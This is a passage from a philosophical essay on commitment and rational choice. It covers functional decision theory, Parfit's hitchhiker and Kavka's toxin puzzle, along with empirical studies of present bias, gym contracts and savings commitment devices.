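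Updateless decision theory is closely related to functional decision theory. Someone who follows it chooses the policy, or rule for what to do in response to each thing he might observe, that is best when judged as if he had not yet observed anything. The best policy includes paying once he reaches town, and he does not revise it when he sees that he has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate functional decision theory in terms of policies, though they say that this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

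These arguments work even if the driver is not very good at reading faces. If she is equally accurate with honest and dishonest travellers, the functional agent should pay whenever her accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent, because his life is worth so much more to him than $1,000. With the exchange game's payoffs, where less is at stake, the threshold is 60 per cent.

But the driver's judgment does have to depend on what the traveller will actually do. If he would have believed his own promise whatever his decision procedure was going to produce, she would have given him the ride anyway. Refusing to pay would not have lost him the ride, so even functional decision theory would recommend keeping the money. It recommends paying in the hitchhiker case because the traveller's belief about himself is accurate, as Parfit's added assumption guarantees.

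### Does this replace binding?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional agents do not need binding precommitments. They and causal decision theorists agree that a causal agent stranded in the desert would gladly bind himself to pay if he could. But binding oneself takes foresight and may take resources, and a man whose car has just broken down may have no way to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. They also object that, by causal decision theory's own standard, its followers should switch to another way of making decisions before meeting such a driver. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence and see nothing wrong with it.

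Parfit would resist the inference that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act as though one had. He thought it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and Gauthier disagreed. On Parfit's view, the traveller should become trustworthy if he can, even though this will lead him to act irrationally when he pays the driver.

Greene's account of a similar dispute helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. He compares decision theory to experimental science, in which a researcher varies one thing and observes the effect on another. One could take travellers who have already reached town and vary whether they pay. Those who keep the money will always be $1,000 better off. Or one could take travellers who are still in the desert and vary the decision theory they follow. Those whose theory has them pay will nearly always survive,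 and the others will nearly always die. Both results are correct, but Greene, who thinks rationality should be closely tied to success, favours the second test.

One objection to this test is that a situation can be invented to punish any way of making decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a predictor who rewards only people who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They reply that it is fair to reward or punish people for what they are going to do, but not for how they decide to do it. The driver meets this standard, since she cares only about getting her $1,000.

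Whether the functional agent is bound depends partly on which of Meacham's two meanings of binding one uses. The agent has no extra option that removes the temptation, and could keep the money as easily as anyone else. He has something closer to willpower. Meacham argued that an agent who follows standard decision theory cannot use willpower to carry out a plan that the theory rejects. Functional decision theory avoids this conflict by changing the theory, so that the agent has most reason to pay when he gets to town. He does not need to have bound himself at any particular moment. Even if he had never thought about being stranded in a desert before his car broke down, he would pay as reliably as someone who had planned for it.

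That reliability comes from stipulating that he always follows the theory. A real traveller would have to be confident that he will still reason this way at the cash machine, when the danger is over and the money is in his hand. If he is confident but wrong, he is a weak binder who mistakenly trusts his decision theory to hold him to his promise, and the driver will find him entirely sincere.

### Commitment theory

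In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes treating functional and updateless decision theory as theories of commitment. People are sometimes better off if they can bind themselves in advance, so he suggests making a single general commitment, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays the driver, and can do so while agreeing with the causal decision theorist that paying is irrational. Schmied thinks this leads to the same choices in practice as functional decision theory and is easier to accept. He offers it as a starting point for discussion and considers the original theories closer to the truth.

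The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's post, suggested that causal and functional decision theory are both right because they answer different questions. On his view, causal decision theory is about which act is rational, and functional decision theory is about which decision procedure is rational. The best procedure can produce an act that is not the best available. He compared this to the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. Schmied disagreed, because defenders of functional decision theory claim that paying is itself the correct act.

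Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected for a similar reason in the LessWrong discussion of Schmied's proposal. He did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational until he had ruled out a better account of rationality, one under which people could act rationally at every point. Schmied answered that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments.

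Yudkowsky objected that the two approaches lead to different choices. A causal agent makes a commitment because of what it will cause, so he has no reason to cover predictions that someone has already made. The resulting agent is nicknamed Son-of-CDT, and a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* explains that it still ignores correlations that existed before it changed itself. Suppose the driver studied the traveller closely last week and decided then whether to stop for him. If he makes a causal agent's commitment this morning, it will cover drivers who have yet to judge him, but not this one. She foresaw that he would not pay her, so she drives past. She would stop for a functional agent, because he would pay her too. Schmied replied that people can ignore this problem, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for it to matter.

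Another commenter doubted that the proposal leaves anything of interest, because everyone already agreed that someone who can first commit to a decision procedure and then follow it should choose one that pays the driver. The commenter thought the only controversial claim was that rationality requires paying even without a prior commitment, and that Schmied's framing drops that claim.

It also leaves open whether people can make such a commitment. Schmied thinks it might be as easy as flipping a switch, since it depends on a moment of understanding. One reader was less sure that he could do it. He was responding to a case that Schmied adapts from the philosopher William MacAskill. A nearly infallible predictor has put a bomb in one of two boxes because it expected the agent to choose the other. The agent can see the bomb, and choosing the other box would only leave him with a few hours of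 cleaning. Under functional decision theory, he should take the box with the bomb and burn to death, because a procedure that chose that box would almost certainly have found it empty. The reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour what his past self would have wanted, or give up a larger sum that he did not need to live on, but he would not burn to death for it.

A commitment with a limit like this is still useful in the desert, provided the traveller knows where the limit is. Suppose he believes there is no limit, but would break a promise to pay more than $10,000. He will pay a driver who asks for $1,000, but if a driver asks for $20,000, he will promise just as sincerely and then not pay.

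## Kavka's toxin puzzle and belief in one's own resolve

Parfit's stranded traveller could not decide to pay because he knew he would not. Kavka (1983) examines the same difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle*, but in a case where no one is waiting for the agent to keep his word.

An eccentric billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that the man trusts completely will check for the intention. The money will reach his account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before the time for drinking, and he can keep it even if he then decides not to drink.

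The contract forbids outside help. The man may not promise someone else that he will drink. Nor may he arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as signing away all his assets to the political party he likes least or hiring a hitman to kill him. He also may not arrange to forget how the offer works or pay a hypnotist to implant the intention. These terms exclude the contracts and deposits that bind people in ordinary life, so he has only his own resolve to rely on.

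### Why he cannot form the intention

The man first plans to take the money and not drink the toxin. But if that is still his plan at midnight, he will not intend to drink. So he considers really drinking it, since a million dollars is well worth a day's illness. Then he notices that drinking won't get him the money, because by tomorrow afternoon it will already be in his account or not. He will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, and he can see this just as clearly tonight.

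The man might try tonight to form an intention to drink the toxin, then change his mind in the morning, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, he intends to intend to drink. As midnight approaches, the man grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin.

The reasoning works like backward induction in the exchange game, where the second mover's last choice leads the first mover to withhold her help. In the toxin puzzle, the man's last choice prevents him from intending, the night before, to drink the toxin.

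Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people give themselves, the man could simply issue one at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink, but it is not a reason to drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. Hume accepted that a man could resolve to help his neighbour but denied that the resolution would bind him, whereas the man in Kavka's case cannot even form the resolution.

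Philosophers disagree about what stops him from intending to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reviews the main answers. One is that only reasons for an act can be reasons for intending it. But people sometimes settle a question early just to stop thinking about it, which is a benefit of deciding and not of the act. Another answer is that nobody can intend an act while believing that he will have no good reason to do it. Alfred Mele offers a counterexample in Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can choose only whether he drinks it on purpose, and his intentions last unless he finds a reason to drop them. He has no good reason to drink, yet he can win the prize, because he knows that he will drink anyway and will have no reason to drop the intention.

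Mele concluded that people cannot form the intention if they believe they will not even try to carry it out. Rudy-Hiller thinks a more basic obstacle is the belief that, when the time comes, they will have no motive that could explain doing the act on purpose. On either view, a belief about tomorrow stops an ordinary person from forming the intention, and that belief can be false.

### Who wins the million

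A man with weak binding can get the money without drinking the toxin. He believes that if he decides tonight to drink it, he will certainly do so tomorrow, so when he decides, the scanner finds a real intention. The next afternoon he discovers that he is not bound and pours the toxin away. He does better than a strong binder, who also gets the money but spends a day in pain. This works because the scanner, like the driver who can only detect lies, checks what the man intends and not what he will do.

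The weak binder can win this way only if he doesn't follow Kavka's argument to the end. He cannot consistently believe that he will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, that he will act on whatever reasons he has then, and that he will drink it. Anyone who sees the conflict must give up one of these beliefs. Someone who knows that he cannot bind himself gives up the belief that he will drink. The weak binder keeps that belief, so he must be wrong about the reasons he will have or about how he will respond to them.

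The person offered the money could wrongly think that he has to drink the toxin to keep it, but reading the contract would correct that. The belief that tonight's decision will stop him from reconsidering tomorrow is harder to correct, because there is no document to consult and the evidence won't arrive until the afternoon. He can hold this belief as long as he doesn't picture the afternoon in detail, or pictures it wrongly. Once he sees accurately how he will reason with the money in his account and the vial in front of him, he can no longer believe that he is bound.

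Weak binding is therefore impossible for the players of standard game theory, who know how they will choose at every later point. It requires someone who is mistaken about himself, as people often are about their willpower. A strong binder will in fact drink the toxin, so he can still expect to drink it however carefully he thinks about tomorrow.

The driver's follow-up questions in the desert work this way. If they lead a weak binder to accurately imagine being at the cash machine, he can no longer promise sincerely.

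### Making the act impossible

The puzzle leaves open whether a person can have the resolve that a weak binder only imagines having. This looks doubtful because, as Andreou describes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, a commitment seems redundant if the person will prefer the act anyway and irrational if they will not.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates the possible answers with a modern Ulysses, who walks home from the office past his favourite bar, the Sirens. His wife Penelope has dinner waiting and he needs sleep, but his friends will see him and call him in. He decides to wave and keep walking. If he will still prefer to go home when he reaches the bar, he had no need to decide beforehand. If he expects his willpower to fail, it is unclear how a decision alone could help. Verbeek is interested in a third case, where Ulysses expects to be fully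 rational at the bar but to prefer the beer. The standard theory implies that he should then go in.

The political theorist Jon Elster thought that such a person needs a commitment device. As Verbeek reports his definition, an agent commits herself by acting now to leave herself only some of the options she would otherwise have later. This act must also be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing later without it. Ulysses, for example, could take a route that does not pass the bar. Verbeek finds two faults in the definition. First, whether an act removes an option does not depend on how easy or burdensome the act is. Second, if Ulysses avoids his friends by going to an evening lecture, he loses the option of the bar but gains options he would not otherwise have had.

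Elster insisted that people need devices to bind themselves because he took preferring one thing to another to mean choosing it when both are on offer. On that view, nobody can choose against his own preference, so Ulysses has to change his situation. He could remove the option, leave a large sum with a friend who may keep it if Ulysses enters the bar, or have a hypnotist make the bar unappealing to him. Kavka's contract bans all of these devices, so if Elster is right, the man with the vial cannot win the money.

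The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro proposed that a decision is itself a binding device. Once Ulysses has genuinely decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar, even if he later wants a beer. The thesis *Rules and Practical Reasoning* similarly argues that rules work by precluding later decisions. Shapiro's view explains why Ulysses goes home and why doing so is rational, without anyone having to choose against a preference. If this view is right, anyone who can make a decision has strong binding.

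Verbeek objects that Shapiro explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, when the question was why he should not. Even if the singing from the bar made Ulysses lose all reason, on Shapiro's view he would still walk home, because he could do nothing else. Deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will, since anyone who genuinely decided to do the right thing would always do it.

Suppose Ulysses decides to go home but spends the night drinking instead. Most people would criticise him for being inconsistent. Shapiro could not, because his theory does not allow a person to make a genuine decision and then act against it. He would have to say that Ulysses never really decided. Verbeek argues that this gets the criticism backwards, since it makes the drinking rational and the supposed decision faulty. On Shapiro's theory, a genuine and rational decision would always be carried out unless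 something outside the person interfered. Verbeek adds in a note that if a person has only one option left when the time comes, a theory of rational choice cannot guide him.

Shapiro's view also creates a problem for weak binding, because it implies that a man who sincerely believes he has decided, and then changes his mind, never decided. He could not have discovered this by examining himself the night before. So even if real decisions do bind, neither he nor anyone who relies on him can tell at that point whether he has made one.

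### Plans and resolute choice

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a less drastic account. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1998) describes plans as a way for people to organise their own activities over time and coordinate with others. Because people have limited time and information, they settle some matters early and fill in the details later. Someone who plans to attend a conference stops considering a faculty meeting at the same hour. He could still go to the meeting, but it would no longer be rational for him to consider it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman calls this rational resistance to reconsideration and stresses that it often comes from habit, without fresh deliberation.

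Plans do not always resist reconsideration. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out Bratman's test, the no-regret condition. A person should stick to a resolution if, at the end of the plan, he would be glad to have kept it and would regret having dropped it. Ulysses passes, assuming he wakes up rested and pleased to have walked past the bar. The man with the toxin fails because drinking it would make him ill for the night for nothing, and he would not regret leaving it. He can see this at midnight, so Bratman's theory supports Kavka's conclusion that a rational planner cannot form the intention to drink.

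The exchange game gives the same result. A second mover who accepts the help and then stays home gets 4 units instead of 3. Because the payoffs already include everything he cares about, he will not regret staying home. Plans, as Bratman describes them, can protect a person from a passing temptation, but they do not help when breaking the agreement still looks better afterwards.

The philosopher Edward McClennen went further and defended resolute choice. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he argues that the standard theory treats a rule as no more than a maxim, so people who follow the theory settle for a second-best outcome when they could all gain by letting rules constrain them. A resolute person would intend to drink the toxin, collect the million dollars, and then drink it and be ill for a day. Someone who chose in the standard way would get no money.

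Rudy-Hiller names McClennen and Gauthier as the most prominent dissenters from the view that an ordinary person cannot form the intention to drink the toxin. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2002) quotes a passage in which Gauthier holds that keeping a commitment is rational if one expects to end up better off than if one had made no commitment, a condition that the man who drinks the toxin easily meets.

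Critics question the comparison because, by the afternoon, the man can no longer choose never to have made the commitment. He can only choose whether to drink, and not drinking is better. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational intention to drink does not make drinking rational, and rejects both Gauthier's argument and an argument from promising oneself to drink. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but its recommendation was irrational and therefore useless to a rational player. McClennen's side can reply that people who reason like the critics never get the million. As with the hitchhiker, the two sides disagree about whether to judge the act or the way of choosing that leads to it.

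Even if McClennen is right that resolute choice is rational, a particular person may not be capable of it. Like the hitchhiker who wrongly trusts his decision theory, a man who finds McClennen convincing could sincerely intend to drink the toxin and still reconsider the next afternoon.

### A decision that gives a reason

Verbeek thinks a decision binds more than Elster allows but less than Shapiro claims. On his account, Ulysses can still walk into the bar after deciding to go home, but doing so would be irrational because the decision gives him a reason against it.

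When Ulysses leaves the office, he expects to prefer the beer later, but he doubts that his preference at the bar door, with friends shouting and no time to think, will reflect what the evening is worth to him. This distrust gives him a reason to decide early. At the bar, his decision is a reason to disregard what he then prefers. He foresaw the change in his preferences, so he has learned nothing new and has no reason to reconsider.

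Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repellent and expects to feel differently in a few years. Mark has no reason to think his older self will judge badly, and should not commit himself to avoiding girls. Verbeek agrees that Ulysses should use a commitment device when he expects to be unable to act on his decision at all.

One objection is that people cannot create reasons just by deciding, which philosophers call bootstrapping. If someone buys a non-refundable ticket to a conference, something in the world has changed and he may have a new reason to go. When Ulysses decides to go home, nothing has changed except that he has decided. John Broome tried to avoid this problem by saying that a decision creates no reason but requires a person either to carry it out or to give it up. Verbeek replies that this does not explain why plans resist reconsideration. Broome's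 requirement would also not help the man with the toxin, who could satisfy it by giving up his decision at 10 a.m.

Verbeek also gives an example in which a decision does seem to create a reason. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. The coin lands tails. She had no reason to favour Jane before, but now it would be unfair to give the treat to Peter. Broome answered that it is fair for Jane to get the treat because Peter would have got it on heads. Verbeek replies that Peter would have got it only because his mother had decided to give it to him on heads.

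I find it hard to extend this example to private resolutions, because its force comes from the children.

 If the mother had tossed the coin to choose between two cakes for herself and then ignored the result, she would have wronged nobody.

Verbeek's account gives mixed support for drinking the toxin. He allows the reasons for making a plan to differ from the reasons for the act, so the million dollars could count in favour of planning to drink. By the afternoon the man has learned nothing unexpected, so he would have no grounds to reconsider. But Verbeek justifies Ulysses' decision by the risk of a last-minute mistake, and the man runs no such risk, because he will be calm, well informed and right that drinking gains him nothing. Verbeek largely accepts Govert den Hartogh's comparison of the earlier self to a doctor whose orders one follows because the doctor is better placed to judge.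 But the man is no better placed to judge at midnight than he will be the next day. The second mover's earlier self in the exchange game is no better placed either, because the second mover prefers 4 to 3 throughout.

### Whether to pay for a device

Andreou argues that if people can be rationally resolute, paying to remove or penalise an option "may be a needlessly roundabout route" to the benefits of cooperation or self-control. Rational agents could resolve to follow the plan and then do so, and would need commitment devices only to make up for irrational lapses. Devices can also be hard to find or set up, and she notes that a procrastinator may put off arranging the one that would stop him procrastinating.

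Suppose a binding contract in the exchange game reduces the second mover's payoff by half a unit. He then gets 2.5 from a successful exchange, while a resolute second mover who needs no contract gets the full 3, but only if the first mover believes in his resolve. She can inspect a contract, so having one may be worth giving up the half unit even if he would keep his word without it. Andreou's argument is therefore stronger for self-control, where nobody else has to be convinced.

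The argument also depends on the person being right about his resolve. A weak binder would find it persuasive and cancel the contract, because he would see no point in paying for what he thinks he already has.

### Predicting and deciding

A person's confidence that he will keep a resolution can come from evidence about himself or from having made up his mind. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons for each. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence, such as her opponent's skill. If she decides to lose, her reasons are whatever she thinks makes losing worthwhile. She expects to lose in both cases, but more evidence for her prediction would not turn it into a decision.

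Suppose a trusted friend tells the man with the toxin that the man always does what he says and will certainly drink it tomorrow. If the man believes this, he predicts that he will drink, but he has not yet decided to. The scanner would detect the belief but no intention. Muttering "I will drink that toxin" does not help either, because repeating a prediction gives him no reason to drink.

Hieronymi rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that people should ignore predictions about themselves when they make decisions. A whistle-blower's certainty that her resolve will hold may be an important part of her reason for coming forward, and her reasoning is sound if the prediction is. Problems arise when what a person predicts he will do differs from what he thinks he should do. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, ought to write a book review but knows that he will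 put it off. Hieronymi thinks he should find a strategy, such as a side bet that raises the stakes, or turn down the invitation to write the review. Simply resolving harder would be irresponsible, because other people are depending on him.

This advice is useful to someone who knows that he cannot bind himself, but a weak binder will not think it applies to him. He believes he is in the whistle-blower's position, where a sound prediction and a good decision agree, when he is really in Procrastinate's. Hieronymi also mentions a gambler discussed by Jean-Paul Sartre, who tries to treat his decision as settling the future without further effort from him. A weak binder makes the same mistake in good faith, because he expects that deciding tonight will spare him the effort he will still have to make tomorrow.

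### What a promise to someone else adds

Kavka allows that it could help the man to promise himself that he will drink, but only if he were one of the unusual people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Anyone else can let himself off as soon as keeping the promise becomes unpleasant. He could not release himself from a promise to another person, which is why the forbidden devices include a promise to someone who would not release him.

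Kavka has to stipulate that this person would refuse to release the man, because a friend who gains nothing from watching him suffer would probably agree if he asked. The first mover in the exchange game has already helped, and so has no wish to release the other player.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, distinguishes a private commitment from a commitment to others, who may then rely on it. Someone who breaks a private resolution is inconsistent, while someone who breaks a promise also wrongs the person relying on it. This is partial binding, so it changes what he does only if he minds breaking the promise enough. In the toxin puzzle, his guilt would have to outweigh a day of pain.

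A promise to someone else can also be insincere, but it is not obvious how anyone could make an insincere commitment to himself. The philosopher David Velleman argued that lying makes it harder for a person to understand his own actions. A man who offers to cooperate while planning to cheat has to imagine how his plan looks to his partner. If she sees through it, he should abandon it, but if she expects him to abandon it, it might work after all, and this reasoning can continue without end. Velleman concluded that being honest makes more sense to the person doing it, which gives him a reason to prefer it. Hinchman replies that a liar's plan only has to make sense to a possible accomplice, who could see through it without spoiling it, and not to the victim. If Hinchman is right, the nature of commitment does not ensure that a promiser will be honest.

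A weak binder isn't lying, so neither argument applies to him. Hieronymi gives the example of Pierre, who knows he is bad at keeping secrets and so should not promise to keep one. Pierre can follow that advice and let his friends decide what to tell him. But a weak binder with the same failing would sincerely promise to keep their secrets, and his friends would tell him everything.

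## People who overestimate their own power to commit

Weak binding is common in everyday life. People pay for gyms they rarely visit, and sincerely promise to start work on Monday but don't. Strotz explained why such plans can fail even when nothing unexpected happens. A person may look forward to a glass of champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason is as strong in March as in August. But if the weight she gives the champagne depends on how far away the day is, it changes as the day approaches. Strotz showed that she will keep to her plans only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra day of waiting reduces a pleasure's value by the same fraction. Otherwise, the plan she thinks best now will generally not seem best to her later.

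Strotz's spendthrift does not foresee this change. She makes a plan, drops it and makes another, often one that begins next month. Someone who does foresee it may precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for her future self. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. Someone who foresees the change but cannot bind herself may use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan she would later abandon and choosing the best of the rest.

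The precommitter has strong or partial binding, and the consistent planner has no binding. The spendthrift has weak binding if she thinks deciding today settles what she will do. She may face the same temptations as the consistent planner and differ only in what she believes about herself.

### Present bias and belief about it

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, describe such people with two numbers. A person's present bias, b, is the weight she gives to anything that is not immediate. If b is 1 she has no bias, and if b is 0.5 she counts every later cost and benefit at half its value. Her believed present bias, b̂, is what she expects b to be when the time comes. A sophisticated person knows her own bias, so b̂ = b. A naive person expects to have none, so b̂ = 1. A partly naive person expects some bias, but less than she will have. (The model also allows for ordinary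 discounting at a constant rate, which makes no difference to the point and can be left out.)

Suppose b is 0.5, and a task costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 a day later. When she plans ahead, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so she values the task at 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 and wants to do it. On the day, the cost is immediate, so she values the task at 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2 and doesn't want to do it.

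A sophisticated person would pay up to 1 now to be bound to do the task. A naive person pays nothing, because she expects to value the task at 8 − 6 = 2 on the day. If a colleague asks whether she will do it, she sincerely says yes.

A partly naive person expects the task to be worth 8b̂ − 6 on the day, which is negative only if b̂ is below 0.75. Someone with a b̂ of 0.8 knows that she has a weakness for the present but still sees no need for binding. Someone with a b̂ of 0.6 expects a value of −1.2, so she thinks that any fine above 1.2 will keep her to the plan. If she signs a contract with a fine of 1.5, payable on the spot, she will pay the fine and skip the task, because on the day doing the task is worth −2 and paying the fine is worth −1.5.

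She would have been better off without the contract. A naive person would not have signed it, and a sophisticated one would have insisted on a fine above 2. Someone who knows a little about her own weakness is therefore the most exposed to a penalty that is too small.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any degree of naivety, however slight, leads to severe procrastination in some situation. Having a choice of tasks can make procrastination worse. Suppose choosing a pension fund quickly takes 2 units of effort and brings a benefit of 3 a day for decades. A naive person with a b of 0.5 does it at once, because by her count waiting a day would save her only 1 and lose her 1.5. Now suppose she could instead compare all the funds carefully, which takes 20 units of effort and brings 10 a day. She plans to do this instead, because it is much better in the long run. But waiting a day now saves her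 10 and loses her 5, so she puts it off until tomorrow, when she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this may be why some employees never invest for retirement.

O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who overestimates her power to commit does not fully learn from experience, or that she comes to recognise her general problem but still underestimates it each time. The second kind of person could admit to a long record of broken resolutions and still make the next one in complete sincerity.

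### When the mistaken belief pays

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), whether naivety does harm depends on whether the cost or the reward comes first. People are always better off knowing themselves when the cost comes first, as with the task, but a naive person can do better when the reward comes first.

The owner of a bottle of wine can drink it on any one of four Saturdays. The wine improves each week, so drinking it is worth 4 on the first Saturday, then 6, 9 and 14. The value of b is again 0.5. A naive owner expects to wait until the last Saturday. On the first Saturday she compares 4 with 7, which is half of 14, and waits. On the second she compares 6 with 7 and waits. On the third she compares 9 with 7 and drinks the wine.

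A sophisticated owner with the same tastes knows that she would drink the wine on the third Saturday. She therefore knows that on the second Saturday she would compare 6 with half of 9 and drink it then. So on the first Saturday she compares 4 with half of 6 and drinks it immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin liken this to the unravelling of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. The farmer who had sold his land had the same problem.

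The naive owner's belief was false, since she never reached the fourth Saturday, but it gained her 5 because it made her overrate the reward for waiting. This gain did not depend on anyone else relying on her belief.

### Gym members and savers

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier compared the contracts people chose with what they did afterwards. They followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years, using billing records and the cards members handed in at each visit. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. The average member in this group could have saved about $600 over a whole membership.

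These members predicted 9.50 visits a month but made 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a typical fee of about $79 would have come to $8 a visit, and the contract would have been a good one. They might have chosen the flat fee to commit themselves to going, since it makes each further visit free. But someone who knows she is lazy enough to need that commitment should also know roughly how often she will go.

Members also overestimated how promptly they would cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract. Members on monthly contracts paid extra for the option to cancel, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members on annual contracts.

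DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, but they acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings. It would not explain the wrong predictions, which people could have made because they overrated their self-control or because they expected to become more efficient at fitting exercise into the week. The second would be a mistake about their circumstances more than their resolve.

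Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a later experiment with 836 new gym members. The average member predicted three visits a week, but members went about twice in the first week and once a week after eight weeks. Researchers offered some of them a gift card worth $30 or $60 for going nine times in six weeks, and the rewards made no significant difference.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a device close to strong binding for people who do foresee the problem. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that stayed locked until a date or savings total the client had picked. The bank allowed exceptions only for medical emergencies, a death in the family or a move away. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only added benefit.

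Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened it. After twelve months, average savings among everyone who received the offer, including those who refused, had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group. This was only 411 pesos, or about $8. If the offer changed nothing for those who refused, those who accepted saved an average of about 1,450 pesos more.

The account barred clients from withdrawing but did not require them to keep depositing. A client saving toward a target amount could even have borrowed the shortfall for five minutes to reach it and withdraw her money, though Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that anyone did.

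### Whether buying commitment shows self-knowledge

There is some evidence that the 28 per cent who opened the locked account knew themselves, though it doesn't show that the rest were weak binders. Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

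The second half is much weaker. Some of those who refused may have had no trouble saving, and others may have wanted to keep their options open. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often. In an experiment reported in *Temptation and Self Control*, Dean (2022) had 124 people choose between payment schemes for doing sums. Some schemes rewarded only one level of effort, while a flexible one rewarded two. Forty-three people preferred having the extra option, and seven preferred not having it.

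Accepting a commitment also doesn't prove that someone expects to fail without it. In an experiment by Toussaert that Dean describes, 120 people were paid to watch a changing number on a screen, and could give up part of their pay to read a story. Forty-three of them most wanted the story removed as an option, next most wanted the choice, and least wanted to be made to read it. Only one of the 43 thought she was likely to read the story if it stayed available. The others apparently wanted to avoid the effort of resisting, or to guard against the chance that they would give in.

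People also accept commitments more readily when they have less to lose. In the studies that Dean lists, an average of 42 per cent agreed to restrict access to their own money, but 63 per cent agreed when the experimenters had supplied the money or goods. The type of commitment may also matter. In a 2020 study by John on that list, 27 per cent accepted a contract with a penalty and 42 per cent accepted a restriction on access. Someone can accept a penalty and still break the contract, as the fine of 1.5 showed.

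A field experiment by Kaur and colleagues, which Dean also covers, gives stronger evidence that some people learn how far they can trust themselves. It involved data-entry workers in the Indian city of Mysore. On some days workers could set themselves a target, and missing it halved their pay, while reaching it earned them nothing extra. They chose a target on 36 per cent of the days they came to work. Having the option raised output by 120 fields a day, compared with an average of about 5,300. Workers who speeded up most as payday approached, a sign of present bias, chose targets more often, and this difference grew as they gained experience.

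In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered commitment contracts with no financial upside in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people, and asked whether the offers reached the right people. Take-up alone is an ambiguous sign, because someone who refuses a contract may have no self-control problem or may be unaware of having one. The researchers therefore also developed a way to estimate perceived and actual self-control problems separately, which in the model means measuring b̂ as well as b.

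### Locking in five choices

The same difficulty arises in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with the exchange game's payoffs. A player who helps a tit-for-tat partner loses 1 now and gains 3 in the next round, when the partner helps in return. When the player plans ahead, each act of help is worth b × (3 − 1), which is always positive. When the moment comes, it is worth 3b − 1, which is negative if b is below 1/3, so a player that biased will keep planning to cooperate and keep defecting.

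Tit for tat copies the other player's last choice, so playing against it means playing against one's own last choice. *Contingencies of reinforcement in a five-person prisoner's dilemma* (Yi and Rachlin, 2004) therefore treats cooperation in such games as self-control and defection as impulsiveness.

*Commitment and Self-Control in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Locey and Rachlin, 2012) tested whether binding helps. People played repeatedly against a computer running tit for tat, earning points they could exchange for gift cards. Some could lock in cooperation for the next five rounds by giving up a few points. Others could lock in only defection, and a control group could lock in nothing.

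Most players who had the option to lock in cooperation or defection used it repeatedly. After long practice, those who could lock in cooperation cooperated significantly more than the control group, and those who could lock in defection cooperated significantly less. Players who had both options strongly preferred to lock in cooperation.

This last result suggests that players understood which pattern served them better. But players who could lock in only defection, the worse pattern, also paid to do so. Players may pay to commit partly because they want to stop deciding, whatever the decision is.

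In a second experiment, Locey and Rachlin removed the lock near the end of the session, and the gains in cooperation disappeared. Players had cooperated more because they were bound, and the experience had not given them the resolve to continue without the lock. A player who concluded from a long run of locked-in cooperation that she was now a reliable cooperator would have become a weak binder.

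Rachlin argues more broadly that people gain from altruism only if they commit to a whole pattern of acts instead of deciding case by case, because each selfish act, taken singly, looks better than the altruistic one. This leaves open what keeps them to the pattern when they have no binding device.

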